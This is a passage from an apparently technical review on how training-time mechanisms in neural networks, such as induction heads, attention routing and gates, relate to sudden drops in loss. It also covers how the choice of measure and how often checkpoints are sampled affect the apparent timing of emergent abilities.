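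Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a rough gauge of how much it learns from earlier tokens in the text. The difference in loss grew from below 0.15 to about 0.4 during training, with nearly all of the change between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a visible bump there, while everywhere else it fell more and more slowly. Models with a single layer, which cannot combine two heads to form an induction head, showed none of these changes.

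The bump did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, so the researchers had no obvious outside cause to blame. Still, many things change during training, and two of them can easily change together. To go beyond the coincidence, they altered the design of the transformer so that induction heads would be easier to form. In what they called the smeared-key architecture, each key becomes a mixture of the current position's key and the previous one's:

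new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, a key automatically contains information about the preceding token, so the model no longer needs the earlier head to copy it there.

If induction heads cause the sudden improvement, it should now come earlier and be possible with only one layer. One-layer models did gain the ability to learn from earlier text, and two-layer models gained it sooner than before. The researchers report that the induction heads, the improvement and the bump all moved together.

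This is much better evidence than two curves rising at the same time, because the researchers changed one thing and the other followed. However, the smeared key helps any mechanism that depends on the previous token, so it could have sped up more than induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also thought other combinations of heads might form in the same period, especially in large models, and they tried the smeared key only in models with one or two layers. Clamping experiments, which hold part of a circuit fixed while the rest of the network trains, can separate these possibilities better.

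They also removed individual heads from small models at different points in training. In the models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the learning from earlier text. This was true from the beginning of the window onward, so the models' performance depended on these heads as soon as it began to improve.

The timing is less precise for the large models. The researchers saved the small models every 50 steps but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large one, mostly spaced so that the step number doubled each time. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so finding two changes in the same window of a large model's training may show little more than that both happened between the same few checkpoints.

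### Why a gate might be learned suddenly

Soni and colleagues describe input and output gating as "jointly necessary", since neither is useful without the other. A small calculation shows how this can produce a long plateau in the loss followed by a steep drop, even if both kinds of gating develop gradually.

Let *a* be the strength of the rule for storing and *b* the strength of the rule for reading, with 0 meaning absent and 1 meaning complete. Suppose memory helps only to the extent that both rules work, so that

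loss = (1 − *ab*)²

Training changes each number in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss. Leaving out a constant factor, this gives

rate of change of *a* = *b*(1 − *ab*)

rate of change of *b* = *a*(1 − *ab*)

The first equation contains *b* because a better storing rule is worth little while the reading rule is weak. The same holds the other way around. If both rules start at a strength of 0.01, training goes as follows, with time in arbitrary units:

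| Time | Strength of each rule | Strength of the two together (*ab*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The loss barely changes for the first half of this period, and then most of the drop happens between times 3 and 5. Starting both rules at 0.001 would delay the drop by about 2.3 units without making it more gradual. If each rule were useful without the other, the loss would fall fastest at the start, with no plateau.

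Real networks have far more than two parameters, but Exoo and colleagues prove something similar for a simplified version of their network. They assume that the network can already add and that each number already carries its letter. They show that the first training step on sums with a letter pushes the second layer mainly towards matching letters with letters, so training starts to build the missing part as soon as the others are in place. Because the proof assumes that some parts come before others, it explains why the last part might be learned quickly, but not why the whole circuit would appear at once.

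The calculation also shows why people can disagree about when the gate is learned. Each rule grows twentyfold between times 0 and 3, while the loss falls by only 8%. Someone who measures the rules separately will conclude that the gate was forming throughout the plateau. Someone who dates the gate by the fall in loss can reply that a label doesn't control anything until it is looked up, so there is no gate until the two rules work together. That is a reasonable way to define a gate, but it settles part of the question by definition. It remains open whether the network's answer begins to depend on the gate only when the loss falls or some time before.

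### A theory of sudden change in attention

The softmax function that turns attention scores into weights may be another source of abruptness. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of how a single attention head learns to copy the token before each position, which is the job of the first of the two heads in an induction circuit. The researchers trained their head to do this directly, so its learning didn't depend on a second head making it useful.

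The theory models the head's attention as a mixture of equal attention to every position and attention only to the previous position, which is what the task requires. It then calculates which mixture is most probable for a given amount of training data, balancing how well the mixture fits the data against a preference for small parameters.

With softmax, the most probable pattern in the main example is close to equal attention until there are about 300 training sequences, and then it switches abruptly to copying. Around this threshold, the two patterns are about equally good and everything between them is worse, so the best solution jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. Networks trained in the usual way behaved as the theory predicted, and their loss dropped sharply at the same amount of data.

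They got a different result for linear attention, which leaves out softmax. With very little data, the head contributes nothing. Above a threshold, about 23 sequences by their formula, it begins to attend equally to all positions. This is a second-order phase transition, in which the new behaviour starts at a definite point but grows continuously from zero. Copying then takes over gradually, with the changeover at around 320 sequences. The researchers call this a crossover, not a second transition. In their theory, reversing the sign of the whole attention pattern leaves it equally probable, and this symmetry breaks at the first transition, when the head takes one sign. The later change cannot be another true transition because the symmetry is already broken.

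Lavie and colleagues conclude that the change under softmax comes with no warning signal. If that were also true during training, it would be the strongest support yet for dating a mechanism by a sudden fall in loss, because there would be no earlier progress to detect. But their theory is about the amount of training data, not training steps, and each point on their curves is a separate network trained on its own number of sequences. The jump at 300 sequences means that networks with slightly more data end up with a different solution from networks with slightly less. It does not show that any one network switched suddenly during training.

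*Assign and Add* gives some reason to doubt that the result carries over. Its network had to learn a similar kind of copying, from each letter to the number after it, and Exoo and colleagues saw the copying emerge slowly over the training steps before accuracy jumped.

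## The case that the gate forms before performance jumps

The slow copying in *Assign and Add* supports the view that a gate forms before the loss falls. To test that view, researchers have to measure the mechanism itself.

### Where progress measures come from

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

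"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" took the finished network apart and found that it adds by rotation. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at five different frequencies, and combines the angles. The paper uses these frequencies to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only those five frequencies contribute to the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed and everything else is kept.

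Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs, while restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. The rise in excluded loss matters more here because it means the network's answers to the training pairs came to depend on the rotation circuit well before its performance on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came in the next phase, as weight decay, a standard pressure towards small parameters, removed the memorised answers.

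But this circuit does arithmetic, not gating, and its plateau depends on memorisation. When a network gets new examples at every step, memorising them does little to lower its loss. If its gate forms before the loss drops, something other than memorisation must keep the loss flat until then.

### Learning where to look

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for hidden progress in a network of this kind. Their main task is a moving-window sum. The network receives 16 numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and has to produce 16 outputs. The first output copies the first input. Every later output is the sum of the input in the same place and the one before it, wrapping around at 17. A sequence might begin like this:

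| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Right output | 5 | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| Inputs needed | 5 | 5 and 9 | 9 and 14 | 14 and 2 |

The network has one layer with a single attention head, followed by a block that processes each position separately. The head uses linear attention because other researchers had argued that softmax can itself cause abrupt learning. The network trained on 256 new sequences at every step.

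Even without softmax or repeated data, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. The network learned the first output early, since that only takes copying, but did poorly on the rest. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one.

To see what the head was doing in the meantime, Gopalani and Hu defined an attention progress measure:

attention progress = (sum of |*A*(*i*, *j*)| over the right pairs) / (sum of |*A*(*i*, *j*)| over all pairs)

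*A*(*i*, *j*) is the weight that the head gives to position *j* when it computes the output at position *i*. A pair is right if that output depends on the input at *j*, so the third output above has two right pairs, one for input 9 and one for input 14. The formula uses absolute values because, without softmax, weights can be negative. While the network produces its outputs, the head can read from between 17 and 32 positions, only one or two of which are relevant. A head that spread its attention evenly would therefore score about 0.08.

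Attention progress rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but attention progress increased notably and the outputs became less repetitive. The loss dropped steeply afterwards.

The task helps explain how routing can improve without much effect on the loss. A sum needs both inputs. If the head finds only one, the other can still be any number from 1 to 16, which leaves 16 of the 17 possible answers open. Getting half of the routing right therefore barely helps, much as a rule for storing is of little use without a rule for reading.

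It is less clear how far the routing had developed by the end of the plateau. Gopalani and Hu say only that attention progress had reached a "nontrivial value" by then. Their measure also counts a weight of −0.3 on a right input as the same amount of progress as a weight of 0.3, although the two could affect the answer quite differently.

They then multiplied the attention weights on the right pairs by a constant, starting at a chosen training step, for every output except the first. Multiplying by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made it much longer. However, the scaling also changes the size of the training signal that passes through the right pairs, so the network may have learned faster partly because it received larger corrections there.

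Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They took the parameters that determine the attention pattern from a finished network, held them fixed and retrained everything else from random values. The plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead froze the final version of the block that follows attention and retrained the rest, and when they froze the final embeddings (the numbers that first represent each token) together with the output layer. Learning the routing was therefore the slow step, even when the block that uses it was already trained.

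These results identify attention as the bottleneck, but they don't quite establish when it forms, because the borrowed attention came from the end of training, not the plateau. Gopalani and Hu also don't explain why the model learns attention slowly.

It is also unclear whether this routing amounts to a gate, because the positions the head must attend to never depend on what the sequence contains. The third output, for example, always needs the second and third inputs, whatever those numbers are. The researchers also trained a two-layer network on a task closer to output gating, in which each sequence specifies a random order and the network has to repeat the earlier items in that order. This network learned abruptly too, and on its plateau it produced the right items in the wrong order. However, the scaling and retraining experiments used the moving-window sum instead.

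### Borrowing attention from the plateau

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding when the routing forms, because they used attention patterns from many points in training. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other facts. The network quickly learned how common each answer was overall. Its loss then plateaued until it began to learn facts about individuals.

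Earlier research had suggested that when a trained network recalls such facts, an early layer gathers the parts of the name, later blocks retrieve what the network has stored about that person, and the last attention layer selects the relevant fact. This selection depends on whether the sentence is about, say, a birthplace or an employer, so it resembles output gating more than the moving-window sum does.

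Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one network. They then trained a new network from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns throughout with those of a single checkpoint. The new network generally learned faster when the checkpoint was later, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau. When the checkpoint came from after the plateau, the new network had no plateau.

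The patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception, because a new network learned more slowly with them than with those of an untrained network. At that stage, the original network attended little to the person's name compared with the words that indicate the type of fact. Its attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau. Routing can evidently get worse before it gets better, so a date that assumes steady progress from the first step would be misleading here.

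Zucchet and colleagues also suggest why poor routing slows learning in the rest of the network. Training adjusts the network by sending information about each error back along the paths that produced the answer. If the last layer barely attends to the name, most of this information goes to irrelevant words, and the parts of the network that should store facts about the person receive little of it. Something similar may explain why the moving-window network learned so quickly once it had the right attention.

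This experiment measures how useful a checkpoint's attention is for learning, not whether the original network's own answers depended on that attention at the time. During the plateau, those answers contained almost no knowledge of individuals, so the selection of facts could have had little effect on them. Of the events that might count as acquiring a gate, the formation of its parts was under way, but there was little for the gate to control.

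### A gate that opens late

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, studied a much simpler network with explicit gates. To test whether gradual learning can produce behaviour that looks like human insight, they gave the same task to 99 people and 99 networks. On each trial, a person saw a cloud of coloured, moving dots and pressed one of two keys. At first, only the direction of motion indicated the right key, and on many trials it was hard to see. Later, without announcement, colour also began to indicate the right key.

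The networks received motion and colour as two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each number passes through a weight *w* and a gate *g*:

output = *g*₁ *w*₁ *x*₁ + *g*₂ *w*₂ *x*₂ + noise

The sign of the output determines the choice. If *y* is the right answer, either 1 or −1, the loss is

loss = ½ (output − *y*)² + λ (|*g*₁| + |*g*₂|)

The second term penalises each gate in proportion to its size, which is known as L1 regularisation. The researchers set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0.07 and did not penalise the weights. After each trial, the colour gate changes as follows:

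change in *g*₂ = α *x*₂ *w*₂ (*y* − output) − α λ sign(*g*₂) + noise

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The first term opens the gate if colour would help reduce the error. The second term, the penalty, pushes the gate towards zero by the same amount on every trial, however small the gate is. As long as colour is random, the first term averages to roughly zero over trials, and the penalty keeps the colour gate close to zero.

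This changes once colour predicts the answer. Take a colour gate slightly above zero and a positive weight, and ignore the noise. The gate then grows if

input × weight × remaining error > λ

The remaining error is the gap between the right answer and the output. The learning rate drops out because it multiplies both sides. The colour input has an average size of 0.22, so the threshold depends on the weight:

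| Colour weight | Input × weight | Error needed to open the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.264 | about 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.088 | about 0.80 |

Löwe and colleagues measured the average size of these weights at the moment colour became predictive. It was 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly to using colour, and 0.4 in the others.

The difference matters because the error varies from trial to trial. Suppose half the trials are hard and half are easy, and motion leaves an error of 0.9 on the hard ones and 0.3 on the easy ones. With a weight of 1.2, the gate grows on both kinds of trial. With a weight of 0.4, it grows slightly on the hard trials but shrinks by more on the easy ones, so it stays shut. Once a gate opens, the gate and the weight behind it speed up each other's growth, like the rules for storing and reading in the earlier calculation.

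The effects of changing the penalty were consistent with a threshold. With a larger λ, fewer networks switched suddenly, and those that did switched later. The researchers also tried L2 regularisation, which penalises the square of each gate. Its push towards zero weakens as the gate shrinks, so a nearly closed gate has almost no threshold to overcome. As a group, the networks trained with L2 learned to use colour sooner, without the wide range of delays or the split between networks that switched and those that did not.

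### Testing for suddenness

Löwe and colleagues did not judge by eye which switches were sudden. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each network's accuracy on the hardest trials and calculated how fast accuracy was changing at the curve's midpoint:

slope = ¼ × *m* × (final accuracy − starting accuracy)

The slope *m* describes how sharply the curve bends upwards. The researchers also fitted curves for 99 control networks, for which colour never became predictive, and corrected each slope for how well the curve fitted. They counted a network as switching suddenly only if its slope was greater than that of every control network. Of the 99 networks for which colour did become predictive, 46 switched suddenly, on average 175 trials after the change. So did 49 of the 99 people, whom the researchers compared with a separate human control group. A larger network with 48 hidden units switched suddenly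 in 18 of 99 runs.

A numerical criterion is an improvement, but this one is more lenient than it sounds. The control networks had nothing to discover, so the slopes of their curves reflect little more than chance fluctuations. Even a fairly gradual improvement can have a steeper slope than theirs if it is large enough. For example, a rise of 20 percentage points has the same slope as a rise of 5 points with four times the value of *m*. Control networks that learned about colour steadily would provide a stricter test of whether the other networks learned about it suddenly.

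The researchers then looked for differences before the switch. When colour became predictive, the colour gates were close to zero in both groups, and only the weights behind them differed. Around the time of the switch, the average colour gate had reached 0.2 in the networks that switched suddenly, compared with 0.01 in the others. By the end, the averages were 0.7 and 0.07.

To test whether the size of the weights mattered, Löwe and colleagues trained 99 new networks. Just as colour became predictive, they set the weights to the average sizes found in the networks that had switched suddenly, but left the gates unchanged. The share of networks that switched suddenly rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. Large weights therefore make a sudden switch more likely but do not guarantee one. The percentage alone does not show whether the remaining networks never opened the colour gate or opened it too gradually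 to pass the test.

Colour was random for the 800 trials before it mattered, so there was nothing useful to learn about it. "Silent knowledge", Löwe and colleagues' term for what these weights contain, therefore seems to overstate what they held at that point. They attribute the large weights to noise, which they added to every adjustment during training. Over those 800 trials, noise of that size would typically move a weight about 1.4 away from its starting value if nothing else acted on it. Without such noise, no network switched suddenly. The sign of the weight doesn't matter, since the gate can become negative to match. A large weight helps the network learn about colour quickly, but it doesn't encode which colour goes with which answer.

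Some learning occurred before behaviour changed. In the networks that later switched suddenly, the average training signal on the colour gate rose from 0 to 0.06 within five trials of colour becoming predictive, but accuracy improved only much later.

### Early routing and early content

Both the moving-window network and the colour network made hidden progress. In the moving-window network, the routing improved during the plateau. The colour network learned the content first, as a large colour weight, and the gate that would let colour affect the answer opened late, close to the jump in performance. Löwe and colleagues therefore provide evidence that a sudden switch can have a hidden precondition, but little evidence that a gate forms early.

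Their use of the word "gate" also differs from its use for attention. In their network, a gate changes during training, but at any given point it is the same multiplier for every colour input. They also point out that the network is mathematically equivalent to a two-layer linear network with the penalty on its second layer, so one could describe the same results without mentioning gates.

A steep drop in loss on the reference-back task is consistent with either order, but a researcher could distinguish them by measuring, at every checkpoint, the share of attention that goes to the step holding the right symbol. If this share rose well before the loss fell, the routing came first. If the share stayed low while a classifier could already recover the register and the instruction from the keys, the network had learned to label its memories before it could select among them.

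### When a partly formed gate counts as a gate

People who date a gate by the fall in loss can again reply that a partly formed gate should not count as a gate. If attention progress is 0.3, seven tenths of the head's attention still goes to positions irrelevant to the answer. Information from those positions mixes with the information the network needs, so the head blocks very little.

When a gate forms gradually, the training step at which it counts as formed depends on the chosen threshold, because the curve has no natural dividing line. One option is half of the gate's final value, which in the moving-window network would be an attention progress of about 0.4. Two researchers with the same measurements could choose different thresholds and, in a long run, get answers thousands of steps apart.

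Whether the network's answers depend on the gate is a less arbitrary criterion. In the grokking network, the rise in excluded loss showed that the answers already depended on the circuit during the plateau. Researchers could run a similar test on the moving-window network by taking a checkpoint from the plateau, spreading the head's attention evenly and seeing whether the loss gets worse. If it does, the incomplete routing was already lowering the loss. Otherwise, the reply is right about that network, and the early rise in attention progress was only preparation.

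### Measuring progress towards a known mechanism

Another weakness of progress measures is that they require knowing what the network will eventually learn. Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies of the finished network to calculate restricted or excluded loss for earlier checkpoints. Gopalani and Hu needed to know which positions the head should read.

For the moving-window sum, a researcher could work out the right positions from the task before training starts, but this doesn't always work. Gopalani and Hu also trained a network on running totals, where each output is the sum of all the inputs so far. The head learned to read the current input and the network's own previous output, which already contains the total up to that point. A progress measure that assumed the head would read all the inputs so far would have missed most of what the network was learning.

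The same problem arises if a network passes through one mechanism on the way to another. A measure built from the final mechanism could stay low while the network relies on an earlier one, and a researcher might conclude that nothing was happening. A measure of resemblance to the finished network will also tend to rise at some point, simply because training ends at that network. The rise is informative only if it comes before the loss falls, and more so if an intervention shows that the loss depends on what is being measured.

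Zucchet and colleagues transferred attention patterns from checkpoints to new networks and ranked the checkpoints by how much they helped a new network learn, so nobody has to specify in advance where attention should go. However, this takes a lot of compute because every checkpoint requires another training run, and it can only be done after the original run.

Barez and colleagues point out that, across the field, nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers studied a finished mechanism and then looked for it in saved checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could not have predicted when the jump would come. A more demanding test would be to work out the mechanism in one run, fix the measure and a threshold, and use them to forecast the jump in a new run while it is still training. The forecast could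 fail because the gate does not form early or because the new network has found a different solution, so researchers would also have to check which mechanism the network learned.

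## The case that the apparent date depends on the measure and the sampling

To check a forecast of a jump, a researcher has to say when the jump happened. This is difficult because a steady change inside a network can look sudden, and can seem to happen at different times, depending on what the researcher measures and how often.

### One steady change, three dates

Take a made-up attention head that has to find one relevant position among 16. A score that goes into softmax is also called a logit. Let the logit for the right position, *x*, start at 0 and grow by 1 every 1,000 steps, while the logits for the other 15 positions stay at 0. The share of attention on the right position is then

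share = *e*ˣ / (*e*ˣ + 15)

Suppose the network gets each answer right with a probability equal to this share, and a strict test awards a point only if all ten answers are right.

| Step | Logit | Attention share | Chance that all ten answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | near 0 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.33 | near 0 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The same steady process gives four different dates, depending on the measure. Judged by the logit, the head starts learning at step 0 and continues at a constant pace. The loss on single answers has completed half of its fall by about step 1,600, the attention share passes one half at about step 2,700, and the strict test score passes one half at about step 5,300.

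Softmax is part of the network, so the head's shift from nearly ignoring the position to attending to little else is a real change, and its midpoint is a sensible date for a gate. But the requirement of ten right answers comes from the test, so a different test would move the date without any change in the network.

### The argument about thresholds

This argument became well known through a dispute about model size. Large language models seemed to acquire abilities such as arithmetic abruptly once they were big enough, and researchers called these abilities emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring often produced the abruptness. If an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

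chance of a fully correct answer = *p*ᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens = *L*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right independently with probability *p*. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability that the whole answer is correct rises from 0.03 to 0.59, with most of the gain above *p* = 0.7. The expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly from 2.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model with a 3% chance of getting each question fully correct will get none right on a 20-question test more than half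 the time.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives full marks if the model rates the correct option highest and nothing otherwise, and the other requires an exact match with the target text. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by counting only the reconstructed images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off.

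Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that real jumps never happen. Their curves compare finished models of different sizes, so they provide no direct evidence about a single network during training. But the same arithmetic applies to patched-subtask accuracy. A patch that raises the probability of the predicted answer from 5% to 45% without changing the network's answer scores the same as one that does nothing. The score can therefore jump while the gate's influence on the output grows steadily.

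*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, objects that the argument does not cover every task, because some, including modular arithmetic, still show jumps under the gentler measures. It also criticises the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their BIG-Bench analysis, which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical difference between neighbouring models. For example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a typical difference of 10, which gives an emergence score of 8.5. This is too low to count as emergent under the criterion, even though performance jumps from 20% to 90% at the last step.

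Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, come closer to addressing training time because they tested checkpoints. They trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and plotted test scores against the loss at each checkpoint. On four sets of exam questions and maths problems, models of all three sizes stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. For two of the exam sets, the researchers repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option, which has no threshold, and the turning point remained. This is good evidence that scoring alone does not explain the flat stretch. But the scores climbed gradually after the turning point, so the results show a definite start to the improvement rather than a sudden acquisition.

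*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests checking whether a jump still appears with a different measure, different test cases or a different prompt, and whether an underlying mechanism changes at the same time. The patching scores of Soni and colleagues partly address the last check. Most studies of learned gates have not reported the other checks.

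### How an average can hide a jump

Measurement can also make sudden changes look gradual. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As network size increased, the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score. A researcher who trained one network per size could see either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on the seeds.

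Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups by switching to a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The groups remained. They also found two groups with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, randomly reinitialized the last attention layer and output layer of each, and trained them further on data that was 10% multiple-choice questions. One group stayed near 0% accuracy because its copies did not produce answers in the required format. The other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The two groups were again distinct when measured by loss.

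These experiments vary size and data, but averages over training runs mislead in the same way. If 20 networks each learn a gate within 100 steps, but do so at different times across a 10,000-step period, their average score rises gradually over the whole period. The three-register results in the Brown study are averages over 22 seeds, so those curves cannot show how quickly any single network learned to gate.

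Averaging the loss over examples also obscures when the network learns the gate. On the two-register task, only a fifth of the answers require something better than the crude rule, so these cases have little weight in the average. A separate loss curve for them would be easy to produce and would probably show more clearly when the gate is learned, but it requires knowing in advance which examples to include.

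### Splitting the loss by direction and by example

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find such groups of examples automatically. Each training step changes all the parameters at once, which moves the model through a space with one dimension per parameter. A direction in that space is a fixed ratio of changes to the parameters, such as one rising by 2 for every 1 that another falls. Their method, POLCA, estimates how much the movement in each direction changed the loss on each example.

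The researchers first choose the directions by calculating, at regular intervals in training, the one in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out any overlap with directions they already have. They expect skills to depend on these directions, because small movements along them have large effects.

Next, for every example and every direction, they estimate the change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints:

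change along a direction ≈ (slope of the example's loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

Suppose that between two checkpoints the parameters move 0.2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and that the loss on the sum 470 + 385 has a slope of −3 in the first direction and +5 in the second. Ignoring curvature, which a further term corrects for, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.6 and the second raises it by 0.5. The ordinary loss curve for this sum shows only the net fall of 0.1, not the 0.6 improvement.

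Adding up these changes over training gives each example a loss curve for each direction. The researchers drop directions in which the average loss rises over the whole run, since these mostly reflect back-and-forth movement. For each remaining direction, they drop the examples whose loss rose along it. A clustering program then groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes, and the researchers look at what the examples in each group have in common.

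One test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves sorted them by place (units, tens and so on), because the network learned the places at different times. It did not separate digits that needed a carry from digits that did not. In the best group, 51% of the digits involved a carry, about what a random mix would contain. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%. Of the POLCA groups, 35.5% showed a sudden change after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had flattened. None of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

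The comparison of best groups somewhat favours POLCA, because it makes a new set of groups for each of up to 50 directions and so has many more chances to produce one that consists almost entirely of carries. Luck is unlikely to explain the result, though, since the second direction the researchers chose yields a group with 90% carries on its own. With individual parameters as the directions, the best group had 79% carries.

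Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English text from Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe in simple grammatical terms. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Some of these groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. These grammatical labels are weaker evidence than the carry labels, because the researchers chose them partly by reading the examples at the centre of each group, whereas the rules of arithmetic determine which digits need a carry.

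Nobody has yet reported finding a gate with POLCA. The method shows that the loss on a set of examples changed along a direction, but a researcher would still have to patch the network to tell whether a gate was responsible. POLCA also needs closely spaced checkpoints. In the arithmetic study, the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps, which they expect would be impractical for large models.

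### Several measures under a smooth loss

Researchers can also look for a hidden change by tracking many properties of a network's output and checking whether they shift together. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. They used five seeds and generated text regularly during training. The loss fell smoothly, but around epochs 230 to 250 the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, and two statistics describing how words were distributed through the text changed sharply.

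Hong and Hong argue that several continuous measures shifting at once rules out an artefact of measurement. That is too strong, because the measures are not independent. One of the two statistics, the index of dispersion, is the variance of a count divided by its mean. The researchers counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and found that the index for correct words fell below 1, while the index for incorrect words rose towards 1. They interpret this as a new regularity in how the model uses words. But suppose each word is correct with probability *p*, whatever the words around it. Then

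index for correct words = 21*p*(1 − *p*) / 21*p* = 1 − *p*

and the index for incorrect words is *p*. If *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first index falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8, without any new regularity in spacing. The other statistic measures how far the same counts depart from a standard random pattern, so it would respond to *p* as well. Much of the agreement between the measures may simply reflect that the model was spelling more words correctly.

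Sampling also introduces a threshold before anything is measured. By default, the researchers had the model always choose the most likely next character, so a small change in probability can replace one character with another throughout the text. Even in this study the date varies with the measure, since the number of different correct words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400.

### Marking stages without naming a behaviour

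A measure that does not depend on any particular behaviour would avoid some of these problems. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is an attempt at such a measure. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes the LLC as the effective dimension of a trained solution. Roughly, it reflects how many parameters affect the loss, and how.

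Imagine a network with one parameter, *w*, whose loss is lowest at *w* = 0. If the loss is *w*², the values of *w* that keep it below a small limit ε form an interval of width 2√ε. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval is wider, and it shrinks more slowly as the limit tightens. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10. In general, the volume of parameter settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to

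ε^LLC

so the LLC is ½ for *w*² and ¼ for *w*⁴. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. For a network with two parameters, *u* and *v*, this gives:

| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | 1 |
| *u*² + *v*⁴ | ¾ |
| *u*² (*v* has no effect) | ½ |

Multiplying the loss by 100 would leave these values unchanged, so the LLC does not measure how steep the walls around the minimum are.

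Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a real network, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an estimate in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Starting from a checkpoint, they moved the parameters at random, with one pull towards low loss and another back to the checkpoint. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these steps, multiplied by a constant. It is low if the parameters can move far without raising the loss much.

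They repeated this at every checkpoint of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no blocks other than attention. To divide training into stages, they looked for plateaus in the LLC curve, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling. Only afterwards did they check what the model had learned in each stage:

| Steps | Changes that Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|
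| 0–900 | The model learns to predict the next token from the current one alone. |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common phrases of three and four tokens. |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form. |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions start to benefit from earlier text. |
| After 17,000 | No significant change. |

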